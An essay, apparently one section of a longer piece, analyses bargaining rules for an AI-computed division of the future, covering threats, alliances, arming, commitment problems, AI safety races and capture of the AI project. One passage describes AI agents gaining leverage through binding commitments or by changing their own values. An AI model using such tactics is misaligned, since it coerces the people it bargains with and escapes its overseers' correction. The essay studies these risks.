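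Treutlein gives a small example, with the moves labelled yield, hold and attack here to make it easier to follow. Party 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Party 2 yields | Party 2 holds | Party 2 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party 1 yields | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Party 1 holds | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without an agreement or a threat, each party holds and gets 3. They can agree on any cell or a lottery between cells. From a starting point of (3, 3), the Nash rule selects (4, 4).

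Now party 2 commits to attacking if there is no agreement. Party 1's best response is still to hold, so the disagreement point becomes (−3, 2). The threat lowers party 2's fallback payoff by 1 and party 1's by 6. The Nash rule now picks a lottery with a one-quarter chance of (4, 4) and a three-quarter chance of (2, 5). The expected payoffs are (2.5, 4.75), and the product of the gains is 5.5 × 2.75, or about 15.1, compared with 14 at (4, 4). Party 2 gains 0.75 from a threat that it would regret carrying out. Party 1 ends up with less than the 3 it would have got if both had held.

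With the same threat, party 2 gets 4.36 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 4 under equal sacrifice, where the threat doesn't help it. The threat raises both parties' ideal payoffs from 4.5 to 5, because each would now accept less, so the comparison between their sacrifices doesn't change. Under the equal-gain rule, party 2 gets 5, the most the table allows. Applied strictly, that rule would give party 1 a payoff of 0, even though party 1 could get 2 without reducing party 2's payoff. *Maximin Relative Improvement* notes that the rule guarantees efficiency only in a weak sense.

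If the parties can also pay each other in units that both value equally, the threat is worth even more. The formula from the linear example then applies, with the largest joint payoff in place of 100. *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) finds the best threats by solving a zero-sum game in which party 1 tries to raise the difference between the fallbacks and party 2 tries to lower it. Here the largest joint payoff is 8 and the attack makes the difference −5, so party 2 gets 6.5 instead of 4. A party improves its share with any threat that would hurt its opponent more than itself. Threats can also cancel out. In the paper's own example, both sides would get −2 without a deal, so they split a joint payoff of 4 evenly, just as they would if neither had made a threat. But if the agreement failed, both would be much worse off than with an even split.

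One of the axioms behind Nash's threat model, as Treutlein recounts it, is that removing some of a party's available strategies cannot improve its result, so acquiring an additional threat at no cost can never hurt. This is more worrying with logarithmic utility, which has no lower limit. In the 10,000-unit example, a weapon that could reduce party 2's holdings from 10 units to a thousandth of a unit would give party 1 about 6,950 units under Nash, 6,430 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 9,999 under the equal-gain rule. The Nash rule always gives each of two parties at least half of its largest possible gain in utility, a fact that *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) uses. But measured from a thousandth of a unit, half of party 2's largest gain takes it only to about 3 units. Under equal sacrifice, the weapon would bring party 1 only 2.5 extra units, because party 2 has only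 10 to lose.

The model assumes that a party will carry out its threat even when doing so hurts it. Treutlein doubts that people can always make such commitments credible, and adds that perhaps rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) give Nash's result a stronger justification and extend it to repeated games, where they find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem. When an AI computes the bargain, whether a threat counts depends on how the AI predicts what would happen without an agreement. If it predicts what party 2 would want to do once bargaining had failed, it leaves out the attack and the starting point is (3, 3). If it takes binding commitments as given, party 2 can benefit from building a weapon that fires automatically and that it cannot switch off.

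### When joining forces pays

If a third party is added to the 10,000-unit example, so that A, B and C each hold 10 units, every rule gives each of them 3,333. A and B can pool their positions in two ways. They could merge, and the AI would treat them as one party with 20 units and a utility equal to the logarithm of its total resources. Or they could remain two parties and commit to attacking C together if there is no agreement, taking 5 of its units and splitting them. The fallbacks would then be 12.5, 12.5 and 5.

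| Rule | A and B each get, if merged | A and B each get, if allied but separate | C gets, against the alliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal-gain | 3,333 | 4,167 | 1,667 |
| Nash | 2,626 | 3,475 | 3,050 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2,593 | 3,490 | 3,020 |
| Equal-sacrifice | 2,501 | 3,334 | 3,332 |

Merging makes A and B worse off under three of the rules because they bargain as one party instead of two. The equal-gain rule divides everything in proportion to holdings, so merging makes no difference. To break even under the Nash rule, the merged party would need a fallback of about 365 units instead of 20.

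An alliance benefits its members if they keep their separate seats and can improve their fallbacks relative to C's. C loses twice as much as each ally gains, so anyone who expects an alliance to form would much rather be in it. Kalai–Smorodinsky rewards this alliance slightly more than Nash does but rewarded the earlier seizure less, so neither rule is always less sensitive to fallbacks. With three parties, Kalai–Smorodinsky can also leave some available gains unused, as *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) shows.

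With three parties, it is also less clear who loses when one of them improves its fallback. Thomson considered a stronger condition, under which only the party whose fallback improves can gain. *On the sensitivity matrix of the Nash bargaining solution* (2007) identifies the bargaining problems in which the Nash rule satisfies a local version of this condition. In the others, a party can gain when someone else's fallback improves, and so may have reason to help improve it. The equal-gain rule avoids this. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) shows that if a rule must make everyone else lose whenever one party's fallback improves, and must also satisfy some further axioms, it has to be a weighted version of the equal-gain rule.

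Recruiting allies who share the same values increases a side's share under the Nash rule but not under the Kalai–Smorodinsky, equal-gain or equal-sacrifice rules, provided that the AI recognises that a gain for one ally is a gain for all of them. In another of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 have identical utility functions, player 3 has different goals, and the two sides divide a surplus of 1. The Nash rule counts the shared gain of players 1 and 2 twice in its product and gives their side two-thirds. The other three rules give each side half, which Treutlein considers wrong in the Kalai–Smorodinsky case because one side has two members. Recruiting an ally helped under the equal-gain rule in the earlier linear example because the ally received a separate portion of the surplus. If Dr. Evil's trillion copies all want exactly the same future, they would add to his share under the Nash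 rule but not under the other three rules.

The disagreement point is what each party would get if the whole agreement failed, but a subgroup may be able to do better by making its own deal. Treutlein describes three players who would each get 3 without cooperating. The Nash rule gives them about 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. Ray and Vohra (2024) propose a version of the Nash rule in which what a coalition could get by itself constrains the agreement but isn't subtracted from its members' payoffs, as a disagreement point would be. A and B together get 6,667 units from the original bargain, so a pooled fallback of 25 would not change the result if the AI treated it only as a constraint. Under this rule, joining forces would benefit A and B only if they could secure a large part of the future by themselves.

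Sometimes no agreement can meet every such constraint. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if each acts alone. The first two can get 8 each by working together, which leaves the third with 5. No feasible agreement gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15, so whatever the AI proposes, either the pair can do better by leaving or the third player gets less than it would if everyone acted alone.

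## Models of arming before a settlement

In the examples so far, only one party armed. If two equal parties both arm, their efforts cancel out and each loses what it spent. Economists who study conflict have worked out how much the parties would spend under different bargaining rules.

### When both sides respond

*Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) contains a model that can be solved by hand. Suppose two sides contest a prize worth 100 and value every unit of it equally (linear utility). Each first buys arms, and its chance of winning a fight is its share of all the arms bought. A fight would destroy half the prize. The sides settle instead, and each gains the same amount over what it could expect from a fight. With linear utility, the other bargaining rules give the same division.

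If neither side had any arms, a single gun would guarantee its owner victory and raise its share from 50 to 75, so the other side would buy guns too. Both sides stop when one more unit spent on arms gains only one more unit of the prize, which happens when each has spent 12.5. They still split the prize evenly, so each ends up with 37.5 instead of 50.

In general, each side spends a quarter of what the winner of a fight would get, regardless of what the prize would be worth under an agreement. The sides would spend the same 12.5 each if they expected to fight, so the prospect of a settlement doesn't reduce arming in this example. Dividing the prize in proportion to each side's chance of winning would double arming to 25 each, while always splitting the prize in half would reduce arming to zero.

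### Why equal sacrifice comes out ahead

Anbarci and colleagues built a model in which different rules for dividing land do give different results. Two agents claim the same land. Each divides its human capital between guns and labour, then uses labour and land to produce a consumption good, "butter". Guns set the odds of winning a fight for all the disputed land. The agents choose their guns first, cannot reverse that choice, and cannot sign a contract limiting guns. They then divide the land by a rule that both knew from the start. Extra land adds less and less to output, so both prefer a certain share to a fight that would win them the same amount of land on average. They therefore settle, and guns matter only because they affect how the land is divided.

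Under every rule, identical agents each get half the land, and a gun takes the same amount of labour to make. The rules differ only in how much land an extra gun would bring. The equal-gain rule induces the most arming, Kalai–Smorodinsky less, and equal sacrifice the least. Since the land is split evenly anyway, both agents do best under equal sacrifice and worst under the equal-gain rule.

Under the equal-gain rule, an extra gun raises its owner's fallback and lowers the rival's, and both changes directly give the owner more land. The labour used to make the gun reduces the total surplus, so the owner bears only part of the loss. Under equal sacrifice, the gun affects the division only through the ideal payoffs. The owner's ideal payoff rises because the rival will now accept less land, but it rises by less than the rival's fallback falls, because extra land is worth least to someone who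 already has most of it. Making the gun also uses the owner's labour, which lowers the owner's ideal payoff and therefore the owner's claim.

The proof establishes the order but not how large the differences are. For a rough idea of their size, let output be the square root of land times labour, with 100 units of disputed land and 100 units of human capital for each agent.

| What the agents expect | Guns per agent | Output per agent |
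| --- | --- | --- |
| War | 50 | 35 |
| Equal-gain rule | 45 | 52 |
| Nash rule | 35 | 57 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | 35 | 57 |
| Equal-sacrifice rule | 27 | 60 |
| A binding ban on guns | 0 | 71 |

Agents arm about two-fifths less under the equal-sacrifice rule than under the equal-gain rule, but each still puts more than a quarter of its capacity into guns. The choice of rule therefore helps much less than a ban would, if a ban could be enforced.

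### Unequal parties

The ranking can fail when the agents are very different or the disputed land matters little to them. The rule then affects how the land is divided as well as how much the agents waste on arms, and an agent who gets a smaller share may be worse off even though less is wasted. In numerical tests, Anbarci and colleagues found that equal sacrifice stopped ranking first only when the differences were substantial, and that neither of the other two rules was ever better for both agents.

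A much stronger party may not want to bargain. In Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, two players invest before they either fight or settle, and a fight requires further spending. Suppose the prize is 100, one player's efforts are four times as effective as the other's, and preparations have a moderate effect on fighting strength (an exponent of one half in the paper's formula). If they expect to settle, both invest 8 beforehand, and the stronger player gets 80. If they expect to fight, the weaker player invests only 0.3 because it will probably lose. The stronger player then wins 94 per cent of the time and keeps about 83 on average after all its costs, compared with 72 from settling. The weaker player keeps almost nothing, compared with 12 from settling.

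In this model, the prospect of a bargain hurts the stronger player because it gives the weaker one a reason to arm. When Schaller and Skaperdas let the weaker player make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the stronger player almost always preferred to fight. The stronger player has to commit to fighting in advance, however, because both would rather settle once they have armed. The model also leaves out physical destruction, which would make fighting less attractive. Still, a clear leader might prefer to stay outside a computed bargain. A designer who gives strength little weight in order to discourage arming may drive away the party best able to stop the launch.

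### Norms against threats

Anbarci and colleagues use their ranking to explain why governments condemn threats while continuing to arm. They begin with Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which renounces the threat or use of force, and with news reports of governments urging others to stop making threats. They take no position on whether such statements are hypocritical, but suggest that they may help sustain a norm under which threats have little influence on the settlement. Equal sacrifice formalizes that norm, and under it the parties spend less on guns.

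Skaperdas adds that such a norm can work even where no government has authority over the parties. Their relative strength rules out settlements worse than war for either side, but usually leaves many others possible. A norm can select one of these without requiring either side to accept less than it could get by fighting.

The model's weak point is that it provides no evidence that criticising threats would lead both agents to expect a threat-resistant rule to decide the division. It shows only what happens if they already expect this. A computed bargain would have an advantage because its designers could write the rule into the AI and publish it, but the parties would still have to believe that nobody would change the rule under pressure before launch.

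### Gains that only an agreement can bring

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, ask whether the prospect of trade reduces arming. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of a resource. They make arms from it and contest whatever remains. If they expect war, each turns a quarter of the joint resource, or 50 units, into arms. That uses up half of the 200 units, and each country has an even chance of winning the other half.

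If they settle, they divide the remaining resource, make different goods from it and trade. The gains from trade depend on σ, which measures how easily one good can replace the other. With a lower σ the goods are less alike, so trade is worth more. Let R be each country's resource and m = 2^(1/(σ − 1)) the factor by which trade multiplies output when the two shares are equal. Each country's arming is then

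- R/(1 + m) under the equal-gain rule, when it arms at all;
- R/(1 + m + σ(m − 1)/(σ − 1)²) under the Nash rule.

Equal sacrifice has no such formula, but it can be solved numerically. With R = 100, the results are as follows.

| σ | Trade multiplies output by | Arming, equal-gain | Arming, Nash | Arming, equal-sacrifice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.4 | 41 | 37 | 31 |
| 2 | 2 | 33 or 0 | 20 | 0 |
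| 1.5 | 4 | 20 or 0 | 4 | 0 |

All these figures are below the 50 units that each country would spend if it expected war. Under the Nash rule, arming falls quickly as trade becomes more valuable but never reaches zero, because a country's first gun would always increase its share.

Equal sacrifice eliminates arming when σ is 2 or lower, because it considers only each side's best outcome, which guns do not change. A country that owned the whole resource would have nobody to trade with and would be no better off than with half of it, so its own best outcome leaves the other country a good share.

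The equal-gain rule has two possible results when σ is between 1.5 and 2. If neither country has arms, neither wants to be the first, since a gun would capture so much of the resource that little trade would be left. If both already have arms, neither wants to give them up. Garfinkel and Syropoulos expect countries that can talk to each other to choose the unarmed result. When σ is below 1.5, only the armed result remains, because the rule leaves even an unarmed rival enough of the resource to trade with, so taking the rest is worthwhile again.

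### Whether gains from AI would have the same effect

Trade prevents arming in this model because each country needs the other to produce something. A party with a sufficiently capable AI might produce everything it wanted without its rivals. It would then lose little by owning the whole future, and the reason for zero arming under equal sacrifice would disappear. The parties might therefore arm even if an agreement over advanced AI were worth far more than present trade.

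A large gain from AI discourages arming only if the parties have to cooperate to get it. Suppose, in Skaperdas's model, that the future is worth 10,000 and each side holds 100 units now. If fighting would wreck the project and leave the winner with only 100, each side spends 25 on arms, which is a quarter of what it holds but a tiny part of what it expects from the agreement. If the winner could launch the AI alone and get 9,000, each side would want to spend 2,250. Neither has that much, so both spend everything they have.

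Parties may also lose much less by arming than they do in these models. Anbarci and colleagues' agents give up butter for guns, and Garfinkel and Syropoulos's countries shrink the resource that they are about to divide. Before the launch of an AI that will create vast wealth, a party that spends most of what it owns on arming loses comfort in the years until launch, which people do care about, but almost nothing in the future that the bargain divides. Even equal sacrifice, which rewards arming only slightly, might then lead parties to arm heavily. They would lose much more by arming if it also made the launch more likely to go wrong, as it does in some models of AI races.

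### Fighting now instead of bargaining later

In the models so far, the parties arm and then settle immediately. If their relative strength will change before the settlement, one of them may prefer to fight first. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational states fight, since war destroys some of what they could have divided. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains it with a rising and a declining state. Both would prefer a guarantee that the rising state will not exploit its future strength, but both know that the guarantee will be worthless once that state dominates.

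*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for this, which also covers coups and civil wars. Suppose two states divide one unit a year for ever, and each values next year's unit at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war would settle ownership for good but destroy a fifth of the stream, leaving 8. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning today, so war is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 to it.

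To keep the peace, the rising state can hand over this year's unit and promise part of what comes later. But if its chance of winning will be p next year, it can then get 8p by fighting, so the declining state will not believe a promise to keep less than that. The declining state can therefore count on at most 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 8p). If the rising state's chance of winning increases only from 30 to 40 per cent, this comes to 7.1 and the states keep the peace. If it jumps to 90 per cent, this comes to 3.5 and the declining state attacks now. In this example, the declining state attacks if p is above about 61 per cent.

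The same thing can happen before a computed bargain. Suppose the equal-gain rule divides a future worth 100, and the parties' fallbacks are 10 and 50 today but will be 50 and 10 at launch. Party 2 would get 70 if the launch were today but will get only 30 if it waits, which is less than the 50 it could get by fighting today. Party 1 would be willing to promise party 2 a share of 55, since being attacked would leave party 1 with only 10. But a launch-day baseline would not reflect that promise, and party 1 would have an incentive to break it later. The parties would also disagree about when to launch, since party 2 would want to launch now and party 1 would want to wait. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before any one state has built superintelligence.

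An AI that enforces the bargain could solve the problem after launch. Powell compares a peaceful settlement with binding arbitration, which both sides in a lawsuit prefer to an expensive trial if their chances of winning are about the same in either. Arbitration is of little use if the loser can ignore the result or go to court anyway. A computed bargain that nobody can undo would be binding in this sense, but it offers the parties no protection while they wait for it.

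Fearon's other explanation for war is private information. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. If Japan had announced how good its army was, Russia would have had no reason to believe it. States often have to do something costly to be believed, such as building weapons or mobilising troops. An AI that could measure each side's strength reliably would remove this reason for arming. But better information does not always bring peace. Powell argues that Britain became readier to fight in the 1930s as it learned how much it would take to satisfy Hitler.

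### Commitments made before bargaining starts

Advanced AI agents might prepare for a bargain without building weapons. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) models this with two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who will divide a contested resource. Each commits to a program, a procedure that determines what it will demand and what it will do if the demands are incompatible. Bargaining begins when each knows which program the other has committed to.

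These programs can be conditional. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, she accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. Before bargaining starts, an agent can do three kinds of things:

- commit itself to a program, or rule some programs out;
- open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments;
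- prepare, for example by thinking longer or by developing better ways to make commitments.

Alice can benefit from not knowing Bob's demand. Bob may want to commit early to a high demand so that Alice has to adapt to it. If she makes sure she can't learn of his commitment, and he knows this, he has less reason to make it because it can't influence her. The danger is that Bob may also avoid learning Alice's demand, leaving them with demands they cannot reconcile.

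Unlike a gun, a commitment may require almost no resources to make. If the agents' demands are compatible, they lose nothing, but if not, they may carry out a conflict that neither wanted. Anbarci and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which each side's choice is the best response to the other's. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will reach one, because they may commit at different times and with mistaken beliefs about each other. This makes DiGiovanni's model more realistic about surprises, but it gives no estimate of how often bargaining would fail. The model also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and leaves out the developers' choices.

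Alice and Bob's commitments could still affect two of the AI's inputs in a computed bargain, even though they would not make demands of each other. A promise to fight if there is no agreement changes the disagreement point when the AI treats the promise as binding. DiGiovanni also counts changes to an agent's own values as commitments, and these would alter its utility function. If an agent came to regard any share below half as worthless, it would not accept an agreement that gave it less than half. The designers could use the agent's earlier values instead if they had a reliable record of them.

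### Which assumptions carry over

The arming models assume that everyone knows the division rule in advance, which would be true if the AI's designers published it early. If the designers left the choice open, the parties would probably also put money and effort into lobbying for the rule that suits them, and the models leave out this lobbying.

The assumption that no contract can limit arming fits great powers better than companies or political movements. Inside a working state, laws forbid some ways of improving a fallback position, such as theft and violence, but they allow a company to buy more computing power or a movement to recruit members.

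All four arming models have two parties, each acting as a single decision-maker. A bargain over everybody's values would have many more parties, and within a party, some of the people who paid for the arms might gain little from the larger share. The models also don't let a party increase its weight by recruiting, so they are of little use for analyzing schemes that weight parties by their number of members.

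The most important assumption is that the disagreement point is the expected result of a fight, and that the parties' guns determine this result. A launch-day baseline has this property if the AI uses the forces that exist at launch to predict what would happen without a deal. If the parties could no longer affect the disagreement point, an extra gun would not change anyone's share. They would then arm only to prevent the launch, seize the AI, or protect themselves in case the bargain never took effect.

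## Whether the incentive would feed AI races and coups

People could race to build powerful AI, or try to seize it, even if they expected no bargain. So whether a launch-day baseline is to blame for a race or a coup depends on what would happen without it. One alternative is winner-takes-all, where whoever gets the AI first controls it alone. Another is fixed shares, which stay the same whatever the parties hold at launch. For parties that dislike gambling, a launch-day baseline makes a lead less valuable than it would be under winner-takes-all, but more valuable than under fixed shares.

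The evidence that this incentive would feed AI races and coups comes almost entirely from models and scenarios. Nobody has observed parties racing to strengthen their position before an AI computes a bargain, or a coup that relied on advanced AI.

### What better odds are worth

In Forethought's scenario, the United States and China compete for 10,000 units of resources, and the loser is left with 1. Suppose one side can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, and both have logarithmic utility. The first row below gives the guaranteed number of units that side would value as much as its gamble. The other rows give its share of the future.

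| How the future is divided | At 50% odds | At 60% odds | Multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner-takes-all | 100 | 251 | 2.51 |
| Launch-day bargain, equal-gain rule | 5,000 | 8,632 | 1.73 |
| Launch-day bargain, Nash rule | 5,000 | 5,939 | 1.19 |
| Launch-day bargain, Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | 5,000 | 5,732 | 1.15 |
| Launch-day bargain, equal-sacrifice rule | 5,000 | 5,054 | 1.01 |
| Fixed equal shares | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.00 |

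Every version of the bargain weakens the motive to get ahead, but none removes it. Under equal sacrifice, the remaining motive is so weak that a small drawback or risk would outweigh it. Under the equal-gain rule, raising a side's odds from 50 to 60 per cent still increases its share by nearly three-quarters.

If the parties have linear utility, a launch-day bargain does not weaken the incentive to accumulate power. Suppose a fight for control would destroy half the future. Raising a party's chance of winning by ten percentage points is then worth 500 units under both winner-takes-all and a launch-day bargain, whichever of the four rules the bargain uses. Only fixed shares reduce the reward to zero. How far a launch-day bargain would calm a race therefore depends on how the people in charge value very large amounts of resources. Forethought notes that people with impartial values may value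 resources more linearly than others do. If so, the bargain would restrain them the least, even though they are the people who most want to reshape the whole future.

### Splitting the future between two powers

Forethought measures utility as the base-10 logarithm of resources, so a side with probability p of winning has an expected utility of 4p. An even split has a utility of log 5,000, or about 3.7, so a side prefers it to the gamble when 4p is less than that. Both sides therefore accept an even split if each has between about an 8 and a 92 per cent chance of winning. At even odds, the gamble is worth 100 units to each side, which leaves another 9,800 to divide in a deal.

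As one side pulls ahead, the surplus that a deal can divide shrinks. It falls to 6,016 units when the leader's odds reach 90 per cent and to 879 units at 99 per cent, when the leader would demand at least 91 per cent of the future. But at 90 per cent the leader would accept as little as 3,981 units, while a launch-day bargain would give it about 8,850 under the Nash rule and 9,994 under the equal-gain rule. Under either rule, most of the leader's share exceeds the minimum it would accept, and this excess makes leading worthwhile.

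This extra share also makes the bargain less valuable to both sides beforehand. Suppose each side is equally likely to be the leader at launch, with a 90 per cent chance of winning a fight, or the laggard, with a 10 per cent chance. A Nash bargain on launch day is then worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 3,190 units, compared with 100 for winner-takes-all, 251 for the equal-gain rule, and the 5,000 each could have had by agreeing on equal shares at the start.

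Forethought's essay goes further and argues that both sides should sign as early as possible, even when one is ahead. The odds may move in either direction while they wait, but on average the surplus from a deal shrinks, because it falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move closer. The leader has some reason to hold out, since it expects its alternative to a deal to improve. The weaker side can compensate it with a slightly larger share, and both still do better than if they wait. The argument assumes that the two sides agree on the odds and that nobody can predict which way they will move. If everyone can see that one side is rising, the commitment problem returns, because the rising side cannot promise not to use its strength later.

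A deal could run for a limited period, perhaps 20 years, if the parties feared binding themselves for ever. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, and Forethought suggests that this may have made the treaty possible. It also warns, however, that the parties might race for position before the renegotiation. Shares would be fixed for most of the term, but as the expiry date approached, the parties would have the same incentive to gain power as under a launch-day baseline. If one side was stronger by then, the new terms would favour it, and the insurance that both had wanted at the start would be lost.

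Some arms treaties have had such terms. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement on AI, had a 15-year limit, after which the parties were to agree on a five-year extension. Either side could also withdraw at six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. In a deal over the future, such an exit clause could be worse than a fixed expiry date, because a party could build up its strength and then choose when to leave.

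Fixed shares also need protection against cheating for as long as they last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause in which the United States and China stop advancing their most capable AI but continue safety research. The pause preserves each side's share of control, but each can still gain by advancing in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a side that cheats needs less and less time to catch up with the most capable AI that existed when the pause began. In Gan's example, the weaker side would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later.

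Each side has to detect cheating and respond before it succeeds, which takes more monitoring when there is less time. In the example, monitoring is worth its cost until month 18.9. Halving the cost extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. Gan compares these figures with the 60 months that a pause would have to last under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause from 2035 to 2040. The figures depend on assumed payoffs and are not forecasts, but they show that even if the bargain didn't reward strength, there would still be a reward for cheating on whatever agreement keeps the peace until launch.

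### Cutting corners to finish first

Racing for a lead can also make the AI more dangerous. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with teams that differ in capability, c, and choose a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

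Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the most capable team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. This would give the second team an expected payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, where e is the level of enmity between the teams. Overtaking is not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. The more capable team therefore wins, but its AI is dangerous if its lead is small or enmity is strong. With two teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 67 per cent when e = 1 and 42 per cent when e = 0.5.

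Shared goals reduce the risk by lowering enmity, e, because a team that shares its rival's aims loses little when the rival wins. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, and CEV was similarly meant to remove the motive to fight. Sharing the prize also lowers enmity between teams whose goals still differ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to firms that promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Pledging half the prize halves the effective enmity if firms value the donations as highly as their own money, and reduces it by three-eighths if they consider the donations 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

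Bova and colleagues also show that a loss which reduces the winner's and the losers' payoffs by the same proportion doesn't change how much safety the firms choose. Because only the ratio between the payoffs matters, a computed bargain can be put into the model. Suppose there are two teams, and without a bargain the first to finish would have a 90 per cent chance of taking all 10,000 units. Both teams have logarithmic utility and regard a disaster as equivalent to ending up with 1 unit.

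| How the future is divided | First finisher gets | Other team gets | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner-takes-all | worth 3,981 | worth 2.5 | 0.89 | 63% |
| Launch-day, equal-gain | 9,994 | 6 | 0.80 | 59% |
| Launch-day, Nash | 8,847 | 1,153 | 0.22 | 21% |
| Launch-day, Kalai–Smorodinsky | 8,489 | 1,511 | 0.19 | 18% |
| Launch-day, equal-sacrifice | 6,242 | 3,758 | 0.06 | 6% |
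| Fixed equal shares | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |

The equal-gain rule makes the race only slightly safer, because both teams have more to lose from a disaster but the difference in utility between finishing first and second stays the same. The other rules reduce the risk by two-thirds or more, but they all leave some incentive to cut corners, which fixed shares would remove.

These percentages depend heavily on what the teams know. If neither knows its own or its rival's capability, the risk falls to 44 per cent under winner-takes-all, 38 per cent under the equal-gain rule and zero under the others. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability. A launch-day baseline would push teams towards more risk, because each party's share would depend on everyone's strength and each would want to measure it in advance.

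In Bova and colleagues' model, a leader that knows it is ahead seldom refuses to share the prize, provided that firms don't dislike the donations too much. Sharing makes rivals less eager to overtake, so the leader can choose more safety, and the lower risk of disaster is worth more to it than the money it gives up. But a firm so far ahead that it could choose full safety anyway only loses by sharing. The model also assumes that the winner keeps its promise, although Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such a wealthy firm might be able to obstruct the courts.

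The risk of catastrophe depends on speed as well as precautions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning it against any one rival by 2.5. In the baseline, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a head start matters half as much, they take 29 months and the risk is 49 per cent. If it doesn't matter at all, they take 55 months and the risk is 12 per cent.

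A launch-day bargain would resemble the middle case if it roughly halved the advantage of arriving early, and fixed shares would resemble the last case. Even with fixed shares, some risk remains because each company counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates. A common speed limit would reduce the risk to 6 per cent. The 75 per cent figure comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan chose how much a head start matters so that the model would produce a fast race. The order of the results is therefore more informative than their size.

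The prize Gan describes is commercial, so dividing the far future would not end every race. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no limit on how fast they develop AI, so each still gains as much from speeding up. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. If someone then announced a computed bargain with a launch-day baseline, the companies would keep their commercial reason to hurry and would also gain from being in a strong position at launch.

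Governments may have high enmity too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, someone who would accept a 20 per cent risk of disaster to keep a rival from succeeding safely has an enmity of at least 0.2.

Their model also predicts that weaker teams take more risks when each team knows only its own capability. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some laboratory evidence for a related effect. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led to unsafe choices. The game was simplified, so the result is only weak evidence of how governments or companies would behave. If they behaved similarly, a launch-day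 baseline would be most dangerous shortly before launch, when a party that was behind would have little time to catch up.

### Seizing resources or seizing the project

Besides working faster, parties could improve their positions by taking what others have. It matters whether they take ordinary resources, such as territory, money and computing power, or the AI project itself.

| How the future is divided | Seizing a rival's resources | Seizing the AI project |
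| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner-takes-all | Pays if it improves the odds of winning | Brings everything |
| Launch-day bargain | Pays through the disagreement point | Brings a larger share, or everything if the captor can change the rule |
| Fixed shares | Brings nothing from the bargain | Brings everything if the captor can change the rule |

Fixed shares remove the bargain's reward for seizing resources, but they can't protect the project meant to apply them. Someone who captured the project could rewrite its instructions and take everything. Forethought raises a similar concern about an impartial force that would enforce a deal between great powers. If the force were strong enough to be credible, capturing it would become "the highest-stakes game in town". Forethought suggests that this might matter less if AI systems controlled the force, because the two sides could design them together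 to be easy to check and hard to tamper with, though nobody has built such a system yet.

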